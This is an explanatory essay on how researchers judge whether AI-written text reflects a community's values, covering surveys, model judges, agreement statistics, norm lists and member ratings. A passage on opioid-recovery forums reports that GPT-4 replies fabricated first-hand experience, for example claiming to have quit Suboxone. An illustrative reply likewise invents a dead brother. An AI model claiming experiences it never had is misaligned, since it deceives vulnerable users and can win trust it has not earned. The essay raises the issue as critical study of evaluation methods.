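# Judging whether free-form text reflects a particular community's values

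## What is being judged when a text is said to reflect a community's values?

Judging whether a free-form text, such as an essay, a story or a chatbot's reply, reflects a community's values means comparing it with what the community's members hold to be good, proper or important. The community may be a congregation, an ethnic group, a nation or an online forum. Editors, clergy and forum moderators have long made such judgements. They became a research problem when language models, the programs behind chatbots, began to write for people in all of these groups. Computer scientists mostly study the problem as "cultural value alignment". *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) reserves that name for fitting models to the values of specific communities, and treats a culture's language, knowledge and conventions as a wider matter. This distinction is hard to maintain because one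 score for "reflects the community" can cover several different judgements.

### One post and two replies

In a fictional online forum for bereaved people, members value listening over advice. They call the dead by name, write briefly, and make suggestions only when asked. On Sundays they keep a thread where anyone may post a memory.

A woman whose husband died eleven weeks ago writes that she still puts out two cups every morning. Today she made Tom's tea and stood there until it went cold, and she does not know why she is telling anyone.

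Reply A is fluent and generic: "I'm so sorry for your loss. Grief is a journey, and there is no right way to travel it. You might try a new morning routine, a journal, or a few sessions with a counsellor. The Sunday memory thread here is also a lovely place to share. Be gentle with yourself."

Reply B follows the forum's customs: "Two cups. I set my brother's plate for most of a year. You don't need a reason to write here. How did Tom take his tea?"

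Both replies come from the same generator, meaning the language model whose text is under judgement. So there was no brother and no plate.

### Five things a score can mean

Most people would call Reply B the better one. Whether a judge should agree depends on the question.

| What the judge scores | The question | Which reply ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the community | Does the text show correct knowledge of the group? | A |
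| Agreement with its values | Does the text do what members think good? | B |
| Voice | Does it sound like a member? | B |
| Acceptability to members | Would members want it on their forum? | B, until they learn that a model wrote it |
| Fair portrayal to outsiders | Would a stranger get a true and decent picture of the group? | Open to argument |

Reply A shows more knowledge of the forum than Reply B because it mentions the Sunday thread, which exists, while Reply B contains no checkable fact about the forum. Such knowledge matters, and a judge can often check it against a reference. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge-based measures from perception-based ones, which assess whether an answer is appropriate and usually need human raters. According to the paper, the make-up of the rater pool then matters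 a great deal, because raters from a dominant culture may call a text fluent when it means little to the community in question. A generator may also know a community's values without following them. It could accurately describe the forum's dislike of advice and still produce Reply A. *CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) scores what models write in difficult scenarios because a questionnaire may only reveal what they know about values.

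Values and voice go together in Reply B, but they don't have to. In the closest real case, *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026) used 17,341 posts from five member-run Reddit forums on recovery from opioid use. GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote replies, and a second model, Llama-3, checked each one against a list of the forums' norms. About 80 percent of the replies used the forums' own vocabulary, such as "subs" for the medicine Suboxone, yet 35 percent gave prescriptive guidance, on doses for example, which the forums' rules discourage. Three experts who read 50 of the exchanges also noticed brief phrases of sympathy followed closely by a plan of action, which is almost exactly the pattern in Reply A.

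The same study shows why acceptability should be judged separately. Members of these forums value first-hand experience, and 30 percent of GPT-4's replies claimed some, including one that claimed to have gone through "quitting subs". That claim would meet a checklist's norm of sharing experience, but the experts saw it as a fabrication that could win misplaced trust. Reply B's line about a brother has the same problem. Members who think a person wrote it will probably welcome it, but members who learn the truth may prefer even Reply A, which contains no invented grief. Readers may judge the same words differently depending on what they know about the writer, which fits the view in *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) that users, not models, give an output its cultural meaning.

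Fair portrayal concerns how a text presents the group to outsiders, and it matters most for stories and descriptions. A stranger might conclude from Reply B that the forum keeps people stuck in mourning. Reply A carries less risk of that stereotype, but it makes the forum look like any other self-help page. *AlignCultura* (2026) counts both faults in its error analysis, which covers stereotyping, treating a varied culture as uniform, hedging until nothing cultural remains, and applying norms in the wrong context. At least one of these faults appeared in 54.9 percent of answers from Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download.

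A text can agree with most members of a community and still portray the group inaccurately. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared 588 morals that people drew from stories with 392 that models drew. The models' morals expressed common values, such as security and benevolence, more often than people's did, and rarer values, such as power and hedonism, less often. Each of the models' morals might pass as typical, but as a collection they are more uniform than people's.

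### From survey items to free-form text

Until about 2024, most researchers asked an easier question: which answer does a model pick from a list? Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, into prompts for nine models. The models wrote nothing at length. The researchers read off the probability that each model assigned to the letters A, B, C and so on, and compared that distribution with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their alignment score for a question is

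alignment = 1 − (distance between the two distributions ÷ largest possible distance),

where the distance is the least amount of shifting along the answer scale that turns one distribution into the other. On most topics, the gap between the models and the US public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise simulated existing sociological surveys, with real participants' answers as the reference.

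Multiple-choice survey questions are appealing because polling experts have already worded them, thousands of people have already answered them, and scoring takes no human judgement. The weak step is using a model's multiple-choice answers to infer what it writes when it isn't given options.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested that step with the 62 statements of a popular political quiz. They gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B the statements in multiple-choice form, then asked for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5's answers mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral's did the same for 23. No statement shifted from disagreement to agreement. The free-text answers also changed with the wording of the request. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave both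 agreeing and disagreeing answers on 13 statements, and Mistral did so on 10. The results undermine the use of a survey as a stand-in for writing, but they don't show that any single piece of writing reveals a model's "real" opinion.

The values inferred from a text can depend on its length as well as its format. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred models' priorities among 301 values from their short decisions on everyday dilemmas and from the order of the arguments in their long answers. The two sets of priorities correlated only weakly. Some of that mismatch may come from using argument order to measure importance, since a writer can put an argument first for other reasons. But priorities inferred from argument order also matched poorly between answers with five arguments and answers with ten or twenty. The five model families tested were small.

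Survey scores have trouble even on their own ground. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for a number instead of a phrase, and often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. More recently, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten standard value questions to twelve models and computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

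ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread across models.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases (42 percent), meaning the noise was larger than the differences researchers wanted to interpret. Even a low ratio would prove little about culture, because the denominator measures differences between models, not between countries.

Evidence on how answer format affects results is mixed. *GYROval* (2026) describes one experiment in which models' choices drifted towards random answers after correction for the order and labels of the options, another in which cultural alignment grew stronger without closed options, and other research that found rough consistency between formats. It is therefore safest not to assume in advance how much, or in which direction, format will change the result. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026)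 adds that many survey methods look at a single token (a word or piece of a word) and so generalise poorly to longer text.

A simpler objection is that even an improved survey would not reveal whether a generator acts on the values it endorses. The bereavement forum's central value is a way of behaving towards someone. A generator may choose "strongly agree" for the statement that listening matters more than advice, on every run and in every wording, and still write Reply A.

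### Measuring norms in open answers

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) lets a model answer freely, uses a model judge to convert the answers into stances, and compares those stances with survey data on human populations. This avoids the artificial answer format, but it still reduces a text to the positions it takes.

In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) used advice from a Danish radio programme instead of a survey. On the programme, which has aired since 2003, a panel of usually three guests discusses listeners' personal dilemmas. From 347 episodes, they took 3,023 dilemmas and the panel's advice on each. They gave the dilemmas to models as an ordinary user would, with a question such as "What should I do?" and no sign of a test. One language model then listed every action that each answer recommended or discouraged, and another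 decided which of these matched actions in the panel's list.

The comparison produces two numbers. Stated agreement is the number of matched actions with the same verdict, divided by the total number of actions in both lists. Explicit agreement is the share of matched actions with the same verdict. If a model proposes six actions and the panel eight, four of them match, and the verdicts agree on three, then stated agreement is 3/14, or 0.21, and explicit agreement is 3/4, or 0.75. Even two identical lists, matched one to one, have a stated agreement of only 0.5.

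Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, came first of the five models in the published ranking, with an average of 0.568 over the two measures. GPT-5 scored 0.521, and Odin, from a Danish provider, came last at 0.484. Mistral Small's lead is weak evidence that it understands Danes best, because it gave shorter and vaguer advice, and long lists of specific steps lower stated agreement whenever the extra steps have no match. Kostiuk and colleagues concede that the guests' advice may show what is respectable in Denmark more than what Danes think, since the guests were minor or major celebrities speaking in public. They also note that they checked the steps of the procedure against human annotators but never measured whether the final score correlates with human judgements of alignment.

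Measuring agreement between pieces of advice suits a programme that exists to give advice, but it would also miss the main value of a community that exists to listen, such as the bereavement forum. Reply A proposes a routine, a journal, a counsellor and the Sunday thread, which gives the method four actions to match. Reply B is good because it proposes almost nothing, so the method has little to match.

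### Three kinds of judge

The most direct method is a member rating, in which a person who belongs to the community reads the text and gives it a score or a label. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) recruited 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, to label 31 short scenes according to whether an AI system had shown some fault, such as stereotyping. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of the 11 questions underlying the scenes. Members can notice things that no written rule mentions, but their time is expensive, and five people are a small sample of a country.

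A deliberative panel is a group of members who discuss texts before they give or revise their judgements. On the forum, one member might praise Reply B's warmth, and another might change the whole group's mind by asking whether the brother was real. The Danish radio panel is similar, except that its guests discuss the dilemma rather than someone's answer to it. Discussion brings out reasons, but it also gives confident speakers a chance to sway the rest.

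A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge receives the text, the criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score, a label or a ranking, often with an explanation. The judge may take texts one at a time, in pairs or as a list. Mittal and colleagues gave each norm its own judge, which answered yes or no. Model judges can read thousands of replies cheaply, which no panel can do, but this doesn't show that they read the replies as community members would.

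### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel judgements of the same text agree. Validity is how far a score measures what its users say it measures. Chehbouni and colleagues link random error, which makes scores inconsistent, to poor reliability, and systematic error, which pushes scores in one direction, to poor validity. A judge that rewards length would give Reply A the higher mark every time, so it would be perfectly reliable but useless as a measure of listening. A judge whose marks for Reply B jump between 30 and 80 is unreliable, so it cannot be measuring anything well. Formal tests of validity start from this distinction but go further.

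Researchers report agreement with a handful of statistics, which are not interchangeable.

- **Pearson correlation** (r) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Adding the same amount to every score in one set leaves it unchanged.
- **Cohen's kappa** compares two raters who sort texts into categories, and removes the agreement that chance would produce: (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If two raters each approve 90 percent of texts at random, they will agree on about 82 percent of them, and kappa will be about zero.
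- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories or numerical scales.
- **The intraclass correlation** estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the texts and not from the raters or from noise. A "consistency" version ignores a steady gap between raters, and an "absolute agreement" version counts it as error.

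A weighted form of kappa treats a small disagreement as less serious than a complete reversal. Ayad and colleagues used it to compare model judges with the majority label of their human raters, and the best judge reached 0.633.

Whether a model judge appears to agree with a community can depend on the statistic used. Suppose forum members score three replies for listening, on a scale from 0 to 100, and give them 20, 25 and 30, while a model judge gives them 60, 65 and 70. The Pearson correlation is exactly 1 because the two sets of scores have the same order and spacing. Correlation does not measure the score bias, which is the constant 40-point gap between the judge's scores and the members'.

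Some other statistics can detect the gap between the judge's scores and the members' scores. The consistency version of the intraclass correlation is also 1, but the absolute-agreement version for a single rater is 0.03. Krippendorff's alpha, computed on the numerical scores, is −0.6, which means more disagreement than chance would produce. If the forum publishes only replies that score at least 50, members reject all three replies while the judge accepts them all, so kappa for these decisions is 0.

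How much this matters depends on the use. The judge picks the same best reply as the members, so someone choosing among the three can rely on it. But it is wrong about all three when the question is whether a reply is good enough for a grieving woman. Subtracting 40 points from the judge's scores would correct them here, but it would work for other texts only if the gap stayed the same. If the judge overrates polished advice by 40 points and plain listening by 10, it can rank Reply A above Reply B when members would do the opposite.

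## What standard is the text compared with, and who wrote it?

Calling a judge 40 points too generous requires a standard to compare it with. For the three replies, that standard was the members' own scores. But getting scores from members is expensive, so many studies use a standard that already exists or one that researchers can assemble themselves. It may be a psychological theory, a list of forum rules, a rubric, a survey or a count of votes. If a congregation has a creed, its scholars can grade texts against it. Somebody wrote or chose each of these standards, and those decisions affect every score that follows.

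### A general theory of values

The easiest standard to obtain is a theory meant to cover all human values, because using it requires no contact with the community. A common choice is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. For each value, a judge decides whether the text upholds it, opposes it or is unrelated to it. Researchers can then compare the results with surveys of what a nation or group considers important.

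Yao and colleagues built CLAVE in 2024 because the models of the time were poor at judging whether a text reflects a given value. It uses two models. A large one reduces the text to a general statement, such as "advocating for personal choice and autonomy in life-affecting decisions". The system replaces this with the closest statement drawn from human-labelled examples, if that is similar enough. A small model trained on those examples then picks the label from the statement and the value's definition, without seeing the original text. The design assumes that the same general statements recur even though people can word a value in endless ways.

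On 1,000 test items for Schwartz's theory, a large model with a plain prompt labelled 54 percent correctly, and the best version of CLAVE labelled 75 percent correctly. A small model trained directly on the labelled texts scored 76 percent, but CLAVE did better than that model when the researchers altered the wording (75 percent against 71) or used texts from another dataset (82 against 76). Models have improved so much since then that these figures are out of date.

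Crowd workers' pooled answers matched the correct labels only 60 percent of the time. The annotators who revised those labels included people who had studied psychology or sociology, so a high score on this test means agreeing with readers who know the theory, and ordinary readers often disagree with them.

A larger problem is that the theory doesn't describe any particular community's values. Reply A and Reply B, the two answers to the widow on the bereavement forum, both express benevolence. The forum's preference for listening over giving advice is a view about how to be benevolent, and none of the ten values covers it. The theory may show that a nation's stories emphasize tradition more than a model's stories do, but it is too coarse to tell a good reply from a bad one on a particular forum.

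### A list of the community's norms

The standard can be a list of norms, such as "listen before you advise". Mittal and colleagues compiled one for the five opioid-recovery forums from three sources. They began with the forums' 42 written rules, dropped those that did not concern written replies, and grouped the rest under six headings, such as respecting anonymity and avoiding self-promotion. To find unwritten norms, they chose 50 posts whose comments had very uneven vote scores, compared the highest-scoring comment under each post with the lowest, and asked what might explain the difference. Finally, they took further norms from 61 research articles on online health communities. The finished list had about two dozen norms.

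The votes reflected distinctions missing from the written rules. Many high-scoring comments shared first-hand experience, but so did some low-scoring ones, which vented the writer's frustrations without helping the person who had asked. A judge given only the instruction "share your experience" would treat both kinds alike.

Taking norms from the literature has the opposite weakness, since some may come from other places. One norm on the list, reflecting a person's thoughts and feelings back to them, has as its only listed source an article about an online peer-counselling platform. GPT-4's replies met this norm 81 percent of the time, which counts in the model's favour even though the list includes no evidence that members of these forums value it.

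The Llama-3 judge for each norm used a definition and, where necessary, examples. About 94 percent of GPT-4's replies respected anonymity, but only 5 percent cited a credible source, and 40 percent offered support that did not fit what the person needed. To check the judges, two graduate students labelled 50 replies for each norm, and a researcher with expertise in substance use settled the final labels. The judges scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on three standard measures of accuracy. This shows that Llama-3 applied the definitions much as the researchers did, but not that community members would agree, because none took part in the check.

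Some of the judges' mistakes came from reading a norm too literally. The judge for "avoid prescriptive guidance" failed a reply that only repeated the dose the person had mentioned. Another judge marked long replies as overwhelming even when the person had asked for detail.

Some norms are good only in some situations, and a more accurate judge wouldn't solve that problem. When one person wanted to stop taking medication for opioid addiction, GPT-4 called the wish "completely valid" and mentioned no risks. The reply validates the person's feelings, as the list recommends, but the experts who reviewed it thought a good helper would have gently asked why. Community members know from experience when to ask a question instead of validating, but scoring each norm on a list separately can't capture that knowledge.

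### Rubrics that members help to write

Community members can also help decide the criteria. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried this with pictures rather than text. They held online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group considered pictures of two objects from its own culture, with spoken descriptions for those who needed them. Participants said which pictures could represent the object to the public, then listed what a good picture must show.

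The researchers used these discussions to write five to ten yes-or-no criteria for each object. A picture passed only if it met all of them. A guide cane, for example, had to be a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and it could not have a curved handle or candy-cane stripes.

The workshops corrected mistakes that a model made on its own. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, and required "a display for visual feedback", which is of no use to a blind person. Participants also supplied preferences that facts alone could not supply. Notetakers commonly have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, so a picture of either is accurate. Blind participants preferred pictures with the braille keyboard because it gives more prominence to tactile culture.

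The researchers still decided what went into the rubrics. They left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape, so the rubrics record only consensus. The rubrics matched the majority view on more than 80 percent of the workshop pictures. But the researchers had used participants' judgements of those same pictures to write the rubrics, so a fair test would need new pictures and new participants.

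Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 300 new pictures, and compared its verdicts with those of a researcher who used the same criteria. The two agreed on 78 to 88 percent of pictures, depending on the object. Those figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the pictures were bad and a judge could often agree with the researcher by rejecting every one. The last column below gives the agreement such a judge would reach, which is the share of pictures that the researcher rejected.

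| Object | Pictures the researcher accepted | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

A judge that rejected everything would have matched or beaten GPT-4o on five of the six objects. GPT-4o did well on obvious features, with 98 percent agreement on whether a cane was white, but agreement fell to 39 percent on whether braille dots formed valid characters. Many of the criteria it handled badly were very important to participants. The same may happen with text, since a judge can check whether a reply on the bereavement forum uses the dead man's name much more easily than whether it shows that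 its writer listened.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) introduces Samiksha, a benchmark that tests chatbots' written answers to health questions in India. The researchers first interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations that do health work with local communities. The representatives described what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. Fifteen paid data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, their native languages.

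Many of these questions would be hard for an outsider to invent. One asks whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue fever. Another asks what to do when older women at home say that a mother should breastfeed immediately after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The researchers chose not to write model answers, partly because they thought a single correct answer would ignore the differences between people's circumstances.

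The community had less influence on the scoring criteria. The organisations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, to reassure people without prescribing, and to consider their family and social setting. One accepted a slightly optimistic answer if it was reassuring, while another wanted complete facts with references. The researchers derived four criteria from these preferences: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. None of them explicitly covers social or cultural sensitivity, and all four would suit a health chatbot in any country.

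Part of the reason is that each chatbot gave only one answer, so it couldn't ask a question and use the reply. Raters could also use their own sense of what is culturally appropriate when judging helpfulness, and in a second task they chose the better of two answers without any criteria. Still, a helpfulness score doesn't show whether cultural sensitivity raised it, lowered it or had no effect.

The people who wrote the questions were also only part of the community. They were between 19 and 36 years old, 14 of the 15 had at least an undergraduate education, and all regularly used chatbots, while many of the people such organisations serve are poor or live in rural areas. The researchers' examples may have influenced the questions too, since several workers wrote questions about rat bites after an example about snakebites.

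### What the public expects

Researchers can use a survey to find out what people expect a text to contain, and it can reach far more people than a workshop. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) used a survey to study omissions, which are easy to overlook. They wanted to know whether chatbots mention religion when people ask everyday ethical questions, such as how to forgive someone or how to save a marriage after infidelity.

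The researchers collected 343 questions, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT and some from partners at religious universities. In the United States, 1,125 people each rated ten questions on a five-point scale for whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The researchers then put 150 of the questions to 27 models, and a model judge gave credit to any answer that mentioned religion at all. Only about 8 percent of the answers received credit.

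The size of that gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. From the ChatGPT conversations, they kept a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion, spirituality or similar beliefs. They then narrowed the 343 questions to the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and models' behaviour. The 8 percent is therefore weak evidence about how often chatbots omit religion in general.

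A fairer figure is the correlation across all 343 questions between people's expectations and models' mentions of religion, which was 0.26. Models were only slightly more likely to mention religion where people expected it more. Even this figure needs care, because average ratings tended to fall around "maybe", the middle of the scale, which left few strong expectations for the models to match. The paper is also inconsistent about grief. According to its abstract, models mention religion more readily for questions about death and meaning than for grief, but the scores for grief in its results section are relatively high.

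The survey measured what people expected to hear, which is different from what they wanted to hear. Participants imagined a conversation between two ordinary people, not an answer from a chatbot. For the question "How old is the universe?", their expectation of a religious element averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, while no model mentioned religion. Someone who expects religion to come up in such a conversation may still think that "about 13.8 billion years" is the right answer. To use the survey as a standard for values, researchers would also have to ask whether people would approve of the answer.

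Counting mentions also doesn't measure how a text treats religion. A text that mocks prayer would get full credit, while one that follows a faith's teaching on forgiveness without naming the faith would get none. Even this simple rule is open to interpretation. The paper's example of an answer with no religious content, written for someone who regrets past mistakes, ends by suggesting a talk with a "spiritual advisor", among other people.

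A national average may not describe any particular community. Participants who were more religious expected more references to religion, although non-religious participants also gave moderate ratings. A congregation that used the average would judge texts partly by the expectations of people outside the congregation.

### Votes and replies

Upvotes are worth taking seriously as evidence of a community's values. Members cast them for their own reasons as they take part in the community, without being asked by a researcher, so survey wording and the wish to please an interviewer don't affect them. Votes also exist in huge numbers, and they can reflect preferences that nobody has written down, such as treating sharing an experience differently from venting about it.

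Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, used votes on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums on topics from science to video games. They called a comment valued if its score was in the top 5 percent for its forum, and not valued if it was in the bottom 70 percent. They left out those in between. They then tested whether models could tell the two groups apart.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen one from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result, 0.74, came from small models trained separately on each forum's votes. GPT-4o reached 0.58 when given only the comment, and 0.62 when also given a description of the forum and the comment being answered. With basic prompts, general-purpose models rejected more than 80 percent of the comments that the forums valued. Adding Schwartz's theory to the prompt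 raised AUROC by at most 0.04. Newer models have since outperformed those tested, so the gap may have changed.

Goyal and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that the model often marked down swearing, short jokes and references that only members would understand, and favored comments that showed effort. Ranking comments by how free they were of toxic language gave an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, which supports the view that a comment's politeness and its value to the community differ.

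The model's mistakes may show that it doesn't understand the forums, that votes measure more than values, or both. Humour is the hardest case because a vote total doesn't show whether a joke reflects a forum's values or just made people laugh. Joking together may be part of what members value on a forum for players of an old online game, while a popular joke on a forum where historians answer questions may just have been funny.

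Timing and visibility cause a different kind of error. Suppose someone on the bereavement forum posts a joke early in a busy discussion. It reaches 2,000 readers, and 5 percent of them upvote it, for a total of 100 votes. A patient, kind reply appears the next morning and reaches only 100 readers, but 40 percent of them upvote it, for a total of 40 votes. Readers were eight times as likely to upvote the kind reply, yet the joke has the higher score. If the site shows popular comments first, the joke will attract more readers and extend its lead. Some people may upvote it just because others have.

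Goyal and colleagues acknowledge these effects, but their method doesn't remove them. They ranked comments across a whole forum, so a comment under a popular post had an advantage over an equally good one under a quiet post. Mittal and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing comments written at about the same time under the same post. This takes more work, but it makes the votes better evidence of what members thought of the comments themselves.

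Replies contain more information than votes because they show how members respond as well as what they like. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) collected 9,947 replies to news about COVID-19 from 207 Reddit forums, taking up to five of the most upvoted replies to each post. GPT-5 described the tone of each reply, and the researchers sorted the tones into positive, negative, and neutral or mixed attitudes. Two Gemini models then replied to the same news.

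The models' attitudes matched the forum's reaction between 59 and 63 percent of the time. Tones picked at random matched 40 percent of the time. The most upvoted reply from a real member matched only 68 percent of the time, because members often reacted to the same news in different ways. By this measure, the models were closer to the most upvoted reply than to chance. They did worse at predicting which news would get a warmer or colder reaction. The rank correlation between their attitudes and the forums' was at most 0.34, compared with 0.57 for the most upvoted replies.

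Matching a forum's overall style was easier than matching its response to a particular event. About 22 percent of the real replies were sarcastic, compared with 37 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies when it had no information about the forum. When the model was given the forum's name and description and told to reason step by step, its rate fell to 22 percent. But the share of its replies whose tone matched a real reply to the same post also fell, from 36 to 31 percent.

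Text that perfectly imitates a community's posts may still not reflect its values. An angry reply to bad news may be typical of a forum even if its members would prefer to be kinder. A judge that rewards text for resembling posts that moderators have left up has the same problem. Moderators may leave a post up because they approve of it, because it breaks no rule or because they never saw it. Such a judge may also favour familiar wording over a thoughtful reply that nobody has written before.

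### When two standards disagree

In a real case from the opioid-recovery forums, the choice of standard reverses the verdict. Some of GPT-4's replies used the word "clean" for people who no longer take drugs. Members use the word themselves, and the list of norms that Mittal and colleagues compiled recommends the forums' own vocabulary, so by that standard the word counts in a reply's favour.

The National Institute on Drug Abuse, a US government research body, advises against "clean" because it stigmatises people who use drugs. The forums also have rules against stigma, and the experts who reviewed the replies followed the institute's advice in applying those rules, so by their standard the word counts against the reply.

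Each side has a reasonable case. Members may find the institute's preferred language cold, and they have a right to describe their own lives. The experts pointed out that members sometimes call one another "high-functioning addicts" as a joke, which sounds different coming from a machine that has never been addicted. More accurate judges would not settle this, because members and experts could each apply their own standard perfectly and still disagree. A study should report the two verdicts separately and name whose standard each one uses, because averaging them would give the reply a middling score that reflects neither group's view.

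## How are members' ratings collected, and what distorts them?

To report members' views alongside experts' views, researchers need a reliable way to ask the members. They define membership, recruit members, train them, choose a question and a scale, and then combine the scores. A poor decision at any step can distort the ratings in ways that later look like facts about the community.

### Defining, recruiting and training members

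The loosest definition of a member of the bereavement forum is anyone with an account, which includes people who visited once and people who joined to sell something. Requiring three months and ten posts would exclude them, but also people who read every day without posting and the newly bereaved, whom the forum exists to help. A congregation could count everyone baptised there, everyone who attends or everyone who says they belong. No definition is neutral, so researchers should choose one before they see any ratings and check whether another reasonable definition changes the result.

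Survey companies and crowd-work sites can supply raters within days. Recruiting inside a community takes longer and raises the question of what members get in return. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine a Vietnamese activist, Thuy, who labels photographs of her country's artefacts for a technology company. The company pays her once, keeps the data, and can then charge her community to use the improved model. This invented example doesn't show how often this happens. They also warn that such work often exposes people to demeaning content about their own group. Both problems are unfair, and they could also distort ratings because the members who mind most may refuse to take part.

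Training should teach people how to use the rating form. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained every rater for the Community Alignment dataset, a large collection of ratings from five countries. They also used attention tests and had people audit the raters' written explanations. These steps catch careless work. But if a trainer also explains which texts deserve high marks, the raters will agree more because they have learned the trainer's standard. That is a mistake when the aim is to find out what members think, though it is fine when raters are meant to apply a rubric.

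### Choosing the question

Three questions that sound alike can produce different answers. Suppose 100 members of the bereavement forum read Reply A, which suggests a journal and a counsellor.

| Question | Members who say yes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of this reply? | 45 | Members' own values |
| Would most members approve of it? | 20 | What members believe the others value |
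| Could a member have written it? | 10 | How typical the reply is |

These invented numbers are consistent with each other. Many members might privately welcome practical advice but assume that the others dislike it, because nobody on the forum gives any. Answers to the second question would then overstate the forum's opposition to advice. Answers to the third are weak evidence of either approval or disapproval, since members sometimes write things that other members deplore.

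Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected ratings on a much larger scale to study how Americans see political slant in models' answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The raters compared answers in pairs, without knowing which models had written them. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, so the measured slant depends partly on who does the rating.

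In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall compares ratings of slant with ratings of quality. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant, although Democrats rated Democratic-leaning answers more highly than Republicans did, and Republicans rated Republican-leaning answers more highly than Democrats did. A group can therefore prefer an unslanted text to one that sounds like its own side. Some of this preference may come from people calling an answer slanted because they already dislike it.

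Hall acknowledges that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong. Slant ratings measure how a text comes across to readers, so researchers who also care about accuracy have to check it separately.

Wingate and colleagues asked people whether they expected religion in an answer. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the researchers want models to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. Asking people only what they expect can't test whether models do this.

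### Choosing the scale and combining the scores

Members can answer yes or no, give a number, or choose between texts. Choosing avoids the problem that one person's 60 is another person's 80, but it doesn't show whether the chosen text is any good. Members could choose Reply B over Reply A every time and still not want it on the forum. The format can even reverse a preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic finding that people sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher number. Two studies of the same community may therefore disagree only because they used different formats.

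Combining members' scores into one loses information. If five members give a reply 90, 90, 90, 10 and 10, the mean is 58, although nobody thinks the reply is middling. A majority vote would approve it and hide the two members' strong objections. Researchers should keep the individual ratings. If some members rate far more texts than others, researchers should also average each member's ratings before averaging across members, so that the most active raters don't count for more than the rest.

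### Scholars or ordinary members?

A community's recognised authorities can judge some things that ordinary members can't. A theologian, unlike most churchgoers, could say whether a paragraph about the nature of Christ contradicts the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that most churches accept. But authorities may be poor guides to what other members think. In a 2026 survey by the research firm Barna, 94 percent of Protestant pastors worried that AI might misinterpret the Bible, compared with 83 percent of practising Christians and 74 percent of US adults, according to Christianity Daily's *94% of Pastors Worry AI May Misinterpret the Bible, Study Finds*. The survey measured worry, so it doesn't show how differently pastors and churchgoers would grade the same text.

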